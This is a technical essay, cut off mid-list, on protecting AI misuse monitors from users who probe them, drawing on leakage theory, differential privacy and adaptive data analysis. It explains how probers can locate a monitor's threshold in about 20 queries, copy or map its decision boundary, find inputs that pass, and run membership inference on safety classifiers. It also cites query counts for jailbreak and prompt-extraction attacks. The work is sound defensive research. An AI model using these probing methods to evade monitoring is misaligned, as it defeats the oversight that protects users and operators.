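# Keeping an AI Misuse Monitor Secret from People Who Probe It

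## What a monitor gives away when it answers

A misuse monitor is a classifier that judges whether a request to an AI system, the system's answer or a whole conversation is misuse. Companies that sell access to large language models run these monitors on their traffic to catch requests such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. They usually publish their rules of use but keep the monitor's exact workings secret, because anyone who knew exactly what it flags could write requests that narrowly avoid being flagged. But a monitor that has any effect on the service changes what some users see, and a patient user can record those changes and use them to infer how the monitor works.

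How fast a user can do this is partly a mathematical question, which older fields have studied under other names. Computer security has a theory of how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets. Differential privacy limits what published answers reveal about any one person in a dataset. Adaptive data analysis deals with analysts who choose each question after seeing the last answer. Much of this work, but not all, applies to monitors.

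Most monitors work in two steps. The classifier gives each input a score, here between 0 and 1, that is higher when misuse is more likely. The monitor then flags every input that scores above a threshold set by the company. The verdict is the monitor's decision to flag an input or not, and the decision boundary separates the inputs it flags from those it lets through. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags.

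What a user learns from a verdict depends on what the company does with it. A refusal is the plainest signal, because it comes at once and applies to one input. If the company instead passes the request to another model, the user can sometimes tell from the quality of the reply. An extra check can cause a delay. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, count timing among the "side channels" through which systems leak information by accident, and they cite work in which the timing of keystrokes on an encrypted connection cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. A ban comes late and may follow many inputs, so the user often cannot tell which one caused it. If the company only logs the flag for its staff, the user learns nothing, but the request still goes through.

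Probing means sending inputs to learn about the monitor. The transcript is the full record of answers a user has received. Leakage is how much the transcript can reveal about the secret.

### Finding a threshold in twenty answers

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and a user can produce an input with any score. The user sends an input that scores 0.5. If the monitor flags it, the threshold is below 0.5; otherwise it is at 0.5 or above. The user then tests the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. Each answer halves the interval, so after 20 answers its width is 2^-20, slightly less than one millionth.

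A user who had to write down all 20 queries beforehand would do much worse. The best fixed list spaces them evenly and leaves an interval of width 1/21, about 5% of the range. Reaching one part in a million this way takes about a million queries. Most queries on a fixed list are wasted because the other answers already determine their verdicts. Adaptive queries avoid this because each is chosen after seeing the earlier answers. Twenty adaptive queries have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, while the fixed list has only 21, since its verdicts switch from "not flagged" to "flagged" at most once.

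Real users can choose their words but can't set the score directly. A classifier represents a text as a long list of numbers, so its boundary is a surface in a space of many dimensions. Even a flat surface in 1,000 dimensions takes 1,000 numbers to describe. At 20 bits of precision each, that makes 20,000 bits, which require at least 20,000 yes-or-no answers. Curved boundaries can take far more. With ten dimensions and ten steps along each, a surface that could bend freely would need a separate height for each of a billion cells. The boundaries of actual classifiers are much less free to bend, and a user who knows how developers build and train classifiers already knows a good part of the description.

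The difficulty also disappears for a user who cares about only one place. Along any single line that crosses the boundary once, the one-dimensional search works as before, and 20 answers locate the crossing to a millionth of the line's length, whatever the number of dimensions. (With text the precision runs out earlier, since nothing lies between two neighbouring wordings.)

### How much one verdict carries

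In information theory, an event of probability q has a surprise of log2(1/q) bits. If a monitor flags 1% of traffic, a flag carries 6.64 bits and a pass carries 0.0145. The average over all verdicts is about 0.08 bits, and a user who can partly predict the outcome learns less. But if a user aims a query at the boundary between flag and pass and considers both verdicts equally likely, the answer carries one bit, about twelve times the average. A company that estimated its leakage from ordinary traffic would badly underestimate what a prober learns.

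Averages of this kind can mislead even when calculated correctly. Issa and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, illustrated here with a 128-bit secret. One system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing useful. A second system always reveals the first 17 bits. Mutual information, the usual average measure, is about 16.2 bits for the first system and 17 for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But an observer can guess the entire secret with probability at least 1/8 in the first system, compared with 2^-111 in the second.

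Their own measure, maximal leakage, is based on how much the output helps an observer guess something that depends on the secret. For each thing the observer might want to guess, the chance of guessing it correctly after seeing the output is divided by the chance beforehand. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. The designer does not have to know what the observer wants to guess, which suits a company that cannot know what its users want from the monitor.

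### Three aims and one counting rule

People who probe a monitor may have different aims. The most ambitious is extraction, which means using the monitor's answers to build a copy of the whole classifier that the user can then query in private as often as they like. A more modest aim is to learn one part of the classifier's boundary, such as how it treats questions about one class of chemicals. The third is to find one input that passes when it should not, and a user with this aim may not care why it passed.

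In all three cases, if only 2^b different transcripts are possible, seeing the transcript multiplies the chance of success at any fixed goal by at most 2^b. To see why, suppose the user's best move without any answers succeeds with probability p. With answers, the user can prepare a different move for each transcript, for a total of at most 2^b moves. Each of these succeeds with probability at most p, so the probability that at least one succeeds is at most 2^b × p. The move for the actual transcript is one of them, so its chance of success can't be higher than that.

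Issa and colleagues prove the rule as a property of maximal leakage, which never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. They also show that the same limit holds if the observer may guess several times, needs only an approximately correct guess, or chooses what to guess after seeing the output. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same calculation to statisticians who reuse a dataset. Because k bits of earlier results have at most 2^k values, the chance of a misleading next result grows by a factor of at most 2^k.

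This limit also applies to users who base each query on earlier answers. In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel (2019) treats the user's whole plan for choosing queries as one choice made at the start. For a system without randomness, he proves that the worst-case leakage is exactly the logarithm of the number of different outputs possible under the most revealing plan. Making random choices during the interaction does not help the user, since they could have made them all beforehand. If a monitor shows one of two verdicts, k answers leak at most k bits. A monitor that also displayed its score to three decimals could leak almost ten bits with each answer, while a limit on the number of flags per account reduces the total to well below one bit per answer.

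The table applies the rule to an example of each aim.

| Aim | Chance before any answer | Answers after which the rule sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a flat boundary with 1,000 coordinates, 20 bits each | 1 in 2^20,000 | 20,000 |
| Locate one crossing of the boundary to 20 bits | 1 in 2^20 | 20 |
| Find one passing input, when 5% of blind attempts pass | 1 in 20 | 5 |

The rule is strong against copying. In the first row, a user with 1,000 answers has at most a 2^-19,000 chance of success, whatever queries they chose. That figure assumes that every boundary was equally likely initially and that only an accurate copy counts as success. Public knowledge about similar classifiers weakens the first assumption. The second needs a careful definition of accuracy, because a program that never flags anything agrees on 99% of traffic with a monitor that flags 1%.

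For the single crossing the rule is exact, since the halving search reaches the limit, but 20 answers are cheap.

For the third aim, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Issa and colleagues point out that a bound of this type has content only while the chance of success without any output is below 2^-b. If 5% of blind attempts pass, the bound has no content after five answers, because 32 × 0.05 is more than 1. This is due more to the high blind pass rate than to the mathematics. Someone who makes 14 independent attempts and learns nothing from any of them still has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through, so the monitor's catch rate matters more against this aim than its secrecy. If only one blind attempt in a million passed, ten answers would raise the chance to at most about one in a thousand, and the bound would be useful again.

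### Kaneko and Baldwin's lower bound

A limit of this kind can also give the minimum number of queries a user needs, based on the bits in each answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose such a limit for people who attack language models. Under their main theorem, an attacker who tolerates an error probability ε needs at least log2(1/ε) / I queries. Here I is the mutual information, in bits per query, between the property the attacker wants to learn and whatever the model shows in reply, taken at its largest over all possible queries.

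The theorem is false as stated. If T is the result of a fair coin toss and one query reveals it without noise, then I is 1 bit and a single query leaves no error, but the formula gives ten queries for ε = 1/1,000.

The proof combines two inequalities incorrectly. Under the first, Fano's inequality, the uncertainty remaining after the queries is at least the original uncertainty H minus the total leakage. The second puts the remaining uncertainty below log2(1/ε). Together they imply that the total leakage exceeds H − log2(1/ε), a requirement that gets weaker as the tolerated error ε shrinks. The paper instead concludes that the leakage is at least log2(1/ε), a requirement that gets stronger as ε shrinks. The proof also measures I before the attacker has learned anything, but an adaptive attacker can use early answers to find a question that reveals more than any opening question could.

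A later version in the paper is correct with a small change. If the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, the number of queries is at least ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I, provided that I is the most information any answer could carry at any stage. For a plain verdict, that is one bit. With K = 2^20 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 18.8, so the user needs at least 19 answers, close to the 20 of the halving search. With K = 2 the result is negative, so the formula sets no limit for a yes-or-no secret. The log2(1/ε) growth of the original does apply to a user who repeats a noisy question until the evidence is good enough.

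In measurements that do not depend on the proof, Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on three tasks: recovering a model's hidden instructions, obtaining harmful output, and recovering text that a model had supposedly unlearned. The attacker needed about a thousand queries to succeed when it saw only the text of the answer, about a hundred when it also saw logits (the numerical scores a model gives to possible next words), and a few dozen when it saw the model's full reasoning. They stopped every run at 2,000 queries, not far above the text-only figure, so the cap may have cut the slowest runs short.

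For methods that adapted to the replies, the number of queries was nearly inversely proportional to the measured leakage, so twice the bits meant about half the queries. The fitted slopes on logarithmic axes lay between −0.97 and −1.03, where exact inverse proportion would give −1. For methods that did not adapt, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26, so extra leakage helped them little or not at all. These attackers studied a model's replies, not a monitor's verdicts, so the query counts do not transfer. The ordering seems safe to carry over, though, and a company that shows users a score or a reason next to the verdict should expect them to learn faster.

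### Differential privacy and randomized response

Counting transcripts limits the total that a user learns. Differential privacy (DP) limits what they learn about one protected item, which might be one training example or one hidden random number. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Take two datasets that differ in a single row, and a randomized procedure that answers questions about them. The procedure is ε-differentially private if every possible set of outputs is at most e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. A typical value of ε is 0.1, for which e^ε is about 1.105. (This ε has nothing to do with Kaneko and Baldwin's error probability.)

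*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the same idea as a test between two hypotheses. An observer sees the output and must decide which dataset produced it. The observer can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference, and DP prevents both error rates from being low at once. At ε = 0.1, an observer whose two error rates are equal is wrong at least 47.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

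The oldest example is randomized response, which, as Vadhan recounts, Warner introduced in the 1960s for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each participant gives the true answer with a probability slightly above one half, say 55%, and the opposite answer otherwise. A single "yes" is weak evidence because it is only 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 times as likely from a person whose true answer is yes as from one whose true answer is no, which corresponds to ε = 0.2. The surveyor knows the flipping rate and can correct for it to estimate the overall share of true yeses, with a standard error of about five percentage points from 10,000 people.

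A monitor could flip its verdicts at random in the same way. Issa and colleagues calculate that a bit which flips with probability p leaks log2(2(1 − p)) bits, so a verdict flipped 45% of the time would leak 0.14 bits instead of 1. This much flipping is impractical, because the monitor would flag nearly half of all harmless inputs and let through nearly half of the misuse it had detected. The protection also wears off if the monitor flips afresh each time, because a user who sends the same input about 540 times and takes the majority verdict recovers the true one with 99% confidence.

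The theory of composition describes how such losses add up. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, begins with the simple bound: k answers, each ε-differentially private, are together kε-differentially private. No smaller figure holds for every possible output. But the outputs that reach it are extremely rare, as the noise in every answer has to point the same way, and in his example that happens with probability 2^-k. If one accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, the total drops to

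ε √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε²/2.

The square root arises because the privacy losses from different answers partly cancel. Steinke defines the privacy loss of an answer as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under one dataset and its probability under the other. This loss always lies between −ε and ε. Some answers favour the true dataset and others favour the wrong one, so the average loss is at most ε²/2, much smaller than ε. Over k answers the averages add up to at most kε²/2, while the random part grows only with the square root of k, as distance does in a random walk. At ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, this formula gives a total of about 5.8 for 10,000 answers, against 100 by simple addition. Below about 28 answers, simple addition gives the smaller figure. By a million answers, the total is near 103, too large to protect anything, and the kε²/2 term makes up almost half of it.

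A system designer therefore sets a privacy budget, the total ε allowed across all answers before the guarantee becomes too weak, and divides it among the answers. More accurate answers use it up faster. The accounting also holds for adaptive queries, which Dwork and colleagues name as the key property of differential privacy for their purpose. According to NIST, the American standards agency, big technology companies and the U.S. Census Bureau have used the method on a large scale. NIST has also issued guidelines for judging vendors' claims about it.

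DP and the counting rule protect different things, and Dwork and colleagues note that neither implies the other. A one-bit answer to "was this example in the training data?" satisfies any limit on length but fully reveals the protected item, while a differentially private answer can be any length. A more awkward problem for a monitor is that DP can hide each training example and still let someone copy the function learned from all of them.

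### What is left to keep secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them, that a system should stay safe even when everything but its key is known, became a general rule of security engineering. Designs get out through staff, suppliers, published papers and patient study, and they are slow to replace. A good key is short and random, and its owner can change it in an afternoon.

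Under this principle, the company should assume that users know the monitor's policy, the kind of classifier, the training method and that a threshold exists. It can still keep secret the threshold's value, the classifier's exact weights, its training examples and any secret seed (the hidden random choices that determine how a particular copy behaves).

Some of these make much better keys than others. A seed comes closest to Kerckhoffs's idea, since it is random and the company can replace it without changing what the monitor is for. The company can easily move the threshold, but only within the range where the false positive rate stays tolerable, and a prober may find it again from the answers to 20 well-chosen queries. The learned boundary is the worst key because it has to follow the real difference between misuse and ordinary use. A competent outsider can therefore guess much of it without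 sending any queries, and any replacement the company trains will have to lie in much the same place.

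## The reusable holdout and the competition leaderboard

A company that runs a monitor keeps two sets of data secret, along with the classifier and threshold. It uses test prompts to measure how much misuse the monitor catches, and a calibration set of harmless requests to choose the threshold. Both lose their value if outsiders learn what they contain. Statisticians call the study of this kind of problem adaptive data analysis, and they began with the hidden test sets used in machine learning.

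To measure a classifier's accuracy, a developer trains it on some labelled examples and tests it on others, called the holdout set. The score is a fair estimate of accuracy on new data as long as the classifier does not depend on the holdout set. Once the developer uses the score to adjust the classifier, it does. After enough rounds of adjustment, the classifier fits chance patterns in the holdout set and scores better there than it would on new data.

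*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) turned this into a formal problem. A mechanism holds n independent examples from a population. An analyst sends it k queries, each asking for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples a classifier gets right. The mechanism must answer every query to within a tolerance α, and the analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

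If the analyst fixes all the queries beforehand, the mechanism can simply report averages over its sample. With 10,000 examples it can answer about 10^20 queries, with 95% confidence that no answer is off by more than five percentage points. If the analyst can choose queries based on earlier answers, this guarantee can fail after far fewer. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that with n examples, an analyst can ask some multiple of α²n random queries and then construct one for which the sample average is wrong by α. In this example, α²n is only 25.

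For example, suppose an analyst submits random guesses for a hidden set of 10,000 yes-or-no labels. Each submission scores close to 50%, typically half a percentage point above or below. The analyst reverses every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all the submissions on each label. Every submission now matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and these small advantages add up while the random errors partly cancel. After about 250 submissions, the vote scores 55% on the hidden set but is still no better than a coin toss on new data.

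### An experiment on pure noise

Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that an analyst can overfit a holdout set without meaning to. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables of random noise and a label from a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the holdout set averaged more than 63% across 100 runs.

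Chance alone accounts for this figure. About 5% of the 10,000 pure noise variables, or roughly 500, pass the check in both sets. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 1.5%. One such variable is useless by itself, but the combined vote of all 500 is correct on 63% of the holdout examples.

The analyst could have written down all 10,000 correlation queries in advance. Only the last query, about the finished classifier, depended on earlier answers, but one such query is enough to cause large errors. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the known error rates. For k queries, the worst error grows like √(log k / n) if all the queries are fixed in advance, but like √(k/n) once there is a second round.

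### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can see the training set but reach the holdout only through the algorithm, which works as follows.

1. It starts with a threshold, for example four percentage points, and adds random noise to it. It also sets a budget of corrections.
2. For each query, it computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout set.
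3. It compares the gap between the two averages with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training average and charges nothing. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average with noise added, takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
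6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the pure-noise experiment, the algorithm removed nearly all of the overfitting to the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, because the algorithm returns the training average whenever the gap between the training and holdout averages is within the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

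Steps 3 to 5 use the sparse vector technique, a differential privacy method for long series of comparisons that rarely come out positive. Under ordinary composition, every comparison would use up some of the privacy budget, but with this technique only the positive ones do.

To see why, suppose we replace one of the n holdout examples, which changes each gap by at most 1/n. If the noisy threshold is also 1/n higher, every gap that was below it stays below it, so all the negative answers stay the same. A small shift in one random number is therefore enough to preserve any number of negative answers, and if the noise is wide enough, the shifted value is almost as likely as the original. A positive answer requires a further shift of 2/n in the noise on that comparison.

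Thresholdout uses Laplace noise, whose probability falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with scale 2σ for the threshold and 4σ for each comparison. Each shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)), so the two together add 1/(σn) to the privacy loss ε. The noisy holdout average adds the same amount. For a budget of B corrections, the total is 2B/(σn), regardless of the number of queries.

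Privacy for single examples also keeps the answers accurate. If an analyst picks a query after seeing ε-differentially private answers, swapping one holdout example for a fresh one from the population changes the chance of picking that query by a factor of at most e^ε. So, on average, the query cannot score much higher on the holdout than on fresh data; at ε = 0.05, the difference is at most about five points. Bassily and colleagues prove a stronger version, which they call a transfer theorem, that covers all the answers at once with high probability.

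In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, provided the budget grows more slowly than n². But the constants are so large that the theorem is of little direct use. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, it requires about 6.9 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one correction. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires.

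### The Ladder

Public machine learning competitions have the same problem. On Kaggle, teams submit predictions for hidden labels, see their score on a leaderboard and try again. Kaggle limits how often a team can submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score it shows. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that the error of such a leaderboard can still grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

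Their alternative publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a required step. Suppose the step is one percentage point and a team's best score is 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% leaves the leaderboard at 70%. One that scores 71.4% appears as 71%, because the algorithm also rounds to the nearest step. The voting trick with random guesses fails because it relies on half-point differences that the leaderboard no longer shows.

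Blum and Hardt prove that with high probability the error stays below a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions, whatever strategy the team uses. They do this by counting the possible transcripts. With a step of η, a score can improve at most about 1/η times, and knowing which submissions improved it and what the new scores were is enough to reconstruct the whole transcript. For 1,000 submissions and a step of five points, their count comes to 358 bits. A leaderboard that showed exact scores on 10,000 labels could reveal more than 13,000 bits.

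With 10,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of step, the proof limits the error to about 16 points at 95% confidence. For a million submissions the limit is about 19 points. Neither figure would satisfy a competition organiser, but a thousand times as many submissions raise the limit by only about three points. The paper also proves that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n) for k submissions and n labels, even if the team fixes all its submissions in advance.

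Practical results were better than these limits suggest. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, the Kaggle version quickly lost accuracy, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also replayed the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the two leaderboards did not differ significantly. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder did no harm there, but not that it was needed.

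A team with several accounts can get around the limit, because each account starts its own ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team. This method works without assuming anything about who owns which account.

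### How many answers 10,000 examples support

The counting rule gives an estimate for any such scheme. For a query fixed in advance, the chance that the average over 10,000 examples is off by more than five points is at most 2e^-50. If the analyst has already received b bits of answers, the chance for the next query is at most 2^b times that bound, which stays below 5% as long as b is no more than about 67.

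The 67 bits are enough for 67 yes-or-no answers, or for ten numerical answers to the nearest percentage point. They allow more yes-or-no answers if positives are rare. Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set and stops after a fixed number of positives. Within 67 bits, it could answer 1,000 questions with up to eight positives, or a million with up to three.

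Differentially private answers do better on large samples. The usual method adds Gaussian noise to each sample average. For k queries on a sample of size n, with a total privacy budget of ε, composition requires noise of about √k/(nε) per answer. Overfitting stays within the tolerance α if ε is about α, and the noise must also be no larger than α. These conditions give n ≈ √k/α², the rate that Bassily and colleagues proved, so the number of queries the method can answer grows with the square of the sample size.

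This rate leaves out constants and logarithms. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) works out explicit bounds and compares them with those of the crudest method, splitting the sample to use fresh examples for every query. Adding noise did better than splitting only when both the sample and the number of queries were large. The table applies the paper's bound for Gaussian noise to a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence.

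| Hidden examples | Answers from fresh examples | Answers with Gaussian noise | Bits under the counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 55 | 716 |
| 1,000,000 | 504 | about 5,500 | 7,208 |

With 10,000 examples, their bound does not guarantee even one noisy answer. With a million, adding noise supports about eleven times as many answers as splitting the data. Later work has tightened the bound, but the loose proof only partly explains the poor figures. With 5,000 examples, Rogers and colleagues built a query that pushed the typical error to within a factor of 2.5 of what their theory allows.

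Most analysts are not trying to overfit, and Rogers and colleagues use this fact in a method called Guess and Check. The method computes an answer and a margin of error from one part of the data, then checks the answer against a separate holdout set. A failed check makes later margins wider. For ordinary analysts, the results were orders of magnitude better than the worst-case bounds. A company that faces deliberate probing cannot rely on this gain, because a hostile user would look for queries that fail the check.

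### The limit at n² queries

Better algorithms can improve the constants, but they cannot get far beyond n² queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved the first such limit, at slightly more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to the order of n². Both results apply to mechanisms that run in a reasonable time, and both assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

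In both proofs, the analyst reconstructs the hidden sample. The analyst knows the population but not which n members are in the mechanism's sample. For each query, the analyst assigns a random bit to every member of the population and asks for the average, and only the analyst knows how common 1s are. Encryption prevents the mechanism from reading the bits of anyone outside its sample, so it can answer accurately only by using the bits of those inside it. Its answers are therefore slightly correlated with each sample member's bits.

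Each answer leans towards any one member's bit by about 1/n, which adds up to k/n after k queries. An outsider's bits also agree with the answers by chance, and this agreement grows like √k. The k/n lean overtakes √k at about k = n². Hardt and Ullman spent roughly n² queries on each of the n members, hence the n³. Steinke and Ullman used a code that identifies all the members with about n² queries in total. Once the analyst knows the sample, they can easily write a query for which the sample gives the wrong answer.

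Such codes come from work on tracing pirated films and software, where a distributor marks every customer's copy differently. The analyst in the proofs has an unusual advantage because it plants secret keys in the population from which the mechanism gets its sample. Later researchers removed that advantage by letting a separate party choose the population, and the limit stayed near n². The limit doesn't apply when the sample is much larger than the number of different examples that could occur, because the sample's averages are then accurate for every query.

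Extra noise does not help a mechanism that has to stay accurate. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a mechanism that publishes the averages of many independent quantities. The paper tests whether a person's data correlate with the errors in those averages. The test works for any method of adding noise if the answers are accurate enough and the number of averages is well above both n and α²n². With n = 10,000 examples, α = 0.05 and quantities that have a standard deviation of 1, α²n² is 250,000.

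Until recently, the best known mechanisms fell well short of that. The older rate of √k/α² examples allows about α⁴n² queries, or 625 here before constants and logarithms. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved in November that about √k/α + 1/α² examples are enough, which raises the figure to about 250,000. Their proof has been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The result matches the known limit, apart from logarithmic factors.

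### Why the answers need randomness

All the mechanisms that reach n² queries for arbitrary data add random noise. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proved that they need randomness, at least against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Such an analyst can make any deterministic mechanism err by more than ten points with on the order of n log n queries. The first version of the result, from July 2026, held only for enormous domains or with a shared source of random values. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues obtained the proof of the general theorem with ChatGPT, using OpenAI's Astra 6 model.

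The attack resembles the search for a threshold in twenty answers, but it searches over whole samples instead of numbers. The analyst lists every sample the mechanism could hold and simulates the mechanism's answer for each one. At each step, the analyst looks for a query on which these candidates disagree enough that any answer rules out at least a tenth of them.

Such a query always exists as long as the mechanism answers accurately. Start with a query that counts almost nobody in the population, and add people one at a time until it counts everyone. The correct answer rises from near 0 to near 1. Adding one person can change the answer only for candidate samples that contain that person, so the candidates cannot all switch from low to high answers at once. Somewhere along the way they split. (This describes mechanisms that look at a query only through its values on the sample, and the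 full proof extends it to the rest.)

For a sample of n = 10,000 examples from a population of 200,000, about 1.2 million queries are enough to identify the sample, whereas n² is 100 million. If the mechanism has b secret random bits, the attack needs on the order of n log n + b queries, so a short random seed adds little protection. Supporting n² queries takes about n² random bits.

However, no real user can simulate every possible sample. Cohen and colleagues also show that against analysts with realistic computing power, a deterministic mechanism can answer n² queries by extracting a short seed from its own data and stretching it into noise with a cryptographic generator. A company can therefore use ordinary pseudorandom noise, as long as the seed stays secret. The Ladder is also deterministic and handles any number of submissions, but the theorem does not apply to it because it gives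 no estimate for most of them.

The limit of n² also assumes independent examples. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies samples whose examples depend on one another, and allows only "concentrated" queries, whose average on a fresh sample would almost certainly be close to the true value. Even with this restriction, mechanisms that add independent noise to each sample average can answer only about n queries instead of n². The proof uses a sample of a few distinct items, each repeated many times. Collections of misuse prompts often look like this because many prompts are small variations on one template. A company that counts every variation as a separate example will therefore overestimate how many questions its test set can answer.

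### Secret test prompts, calibration sets and the monitor's rule

These methods suit a company that lets others measure something on its hidden data. For example, it might let outside firms test their own classifiers on its secret misuse prompts. Each score is an average over the prompts, and a firm that adjusts its classifier after every score will gradually fit it to those prompts. A Ladder would slow this down with little effect on honest firms. The company's developers need the same protection if they keep adjusting the monitor to one test set, because they will otherwise overestimate how much misuse it catches.

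A monitor's verdicts are harder to protect because each one concerns a single input that the user wrote. The sparse vector technique relies on averages that no single example can change by more than 1/n, but one training example can be enough to flip a verdict near the decision boundary. Thresholdout can stop answering when its budget runs out, but a monitor that did so would have to block all requests or let them all through. If all users shared one budget, a hostile user could exhaust it on purpose.

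The methods protect the sample but not the rule that the company derives from it, even when they work perfectly. Suppose the company sets its threshold so that 1% of 10,000 harmless calibration requests score above it. Replacing one request changes that share by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a little noise in the choice of threshold is enough to hide whether any particular request was in the set. But a user who can control the score can still find the threshold in about 20 answers. The threshold reflects how harmless requests score in general, and methods for adaptive data analysis are designed to report such facts accurately to anyone who asks.

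## Private prediction and the examples a classifier learned from

A misuse monitor is trained on labelled conversations, some of which may come from real users. In a membership inference attack, someone uses the monitor's answers to infer whether a particular conversation was among them. The attacker needs a copy of the conversation, or a good guess at its wording, and can learn that the company kept it and trained on it. This could expose someone who told a chatbot about self-harm, or show a prober which misuse prompts the company has already collected.

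The attack works because classifiers memorise training data, so they are often more confident about an example from that data than about a similar one outside it. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) cites experiments in which the attack succeeded through Amazon's and Google's prediction services, without access to the models themselves. The paper's remedy, private prediction, applies differential privacy to the classifier's answers.

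### Membership inference on safety classifiers

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, May 2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of this attack on safety classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to label text as safe or unsafe. They used public datasets in place of a company's private records. Some classifiers judged single prompts, some judged whole conversations, and some judged several conversations by the same person. The unsafe examples for this last group came from emotional-support chats and therapy transcripts. The training sets were small, with 800 to 5,000 examples each.

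The attacker sends a candidate conversation to the target classifier and sees its score. A reference classifier, trained on other data, scores the same conversation. If the target is much more confident of the correct label than the reference, the conversation was probably in the target's training set. Hughes and colleagues added a step that uses a third classifier to select the conversations it finds hardest to label. The target and reference are both confident on easy examples, so comparing them shows little. The target's confidence on an ambiguous example is more likely to come from having memorized it.

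According to the abstract, the attack recovered 19% of the conversations that a classifier had flagged for user distress, at a 5% false positive rate. Recovering a conversation means confirming that it was in the training set, not reading an unknown one. The false positive rate is the share of conversations outside the training set that the attacker mistakes for members. The attack's usefulness depends on how many of the candidates were in the training set. If 100 out of 10,000 were, the attacker would correctly identify 19 and wrongly pick 495 others.

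The abstract also puts the result at 3.5 times what existing attacks achieve, but the detailed results do not support this. At that ratio, existing attacks would recover about 5.4%, barely above the 5% expected from random guessing. But the appendix lists 18.9% for the ordinary attack, without the selection step, on one of the classifiers for several conversations, and more than 16% on two others.

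Selecting hard examples does help the attack by other measures. One is the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training set, where 0.5 is chance. For a classifier that screened Reddit posts for depression, selection raised this probability from 0.61–0.65 to 0.87. That test used only 20 selected posts per label, so the figure is rough.

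Removing the vulnerable examples from the training set did not look promising, because Hughes and colleagues found nothing distinctive about their content. Adding Laplace noise to the classifier's raw scores worked better. A little noise lowered the attack's ranking measure by two to five points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. More noise lowered the ranking measure from 0.87 to 0.70 on the smallest model. Hughes and colleagues report no ε for this defence, and repeated queries would weaken it, as they weaken randomized response. They did not test differentially private training.

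How developers enlarge a small training set also affects how well the attack works. Adding exact copies of the examples made the attack stronger, while adding paraphrases made it weaker and still made the classifier more accurate than one trained without them.

These attackers saw scores and had a reference classifier trained on similar data. A monitor that shows only verdicts reveals less per answer, but the study did not measure how much less.

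### A vote among 263 models

Private prediction keeps the model hidden and makes the whole transcript ε-differentially private with respect to the training examples, whatever queries the user chooses. Dwork and Feldman's standard construction does this for one query as follows.

1. Divide the training examples at random into r separate parts.
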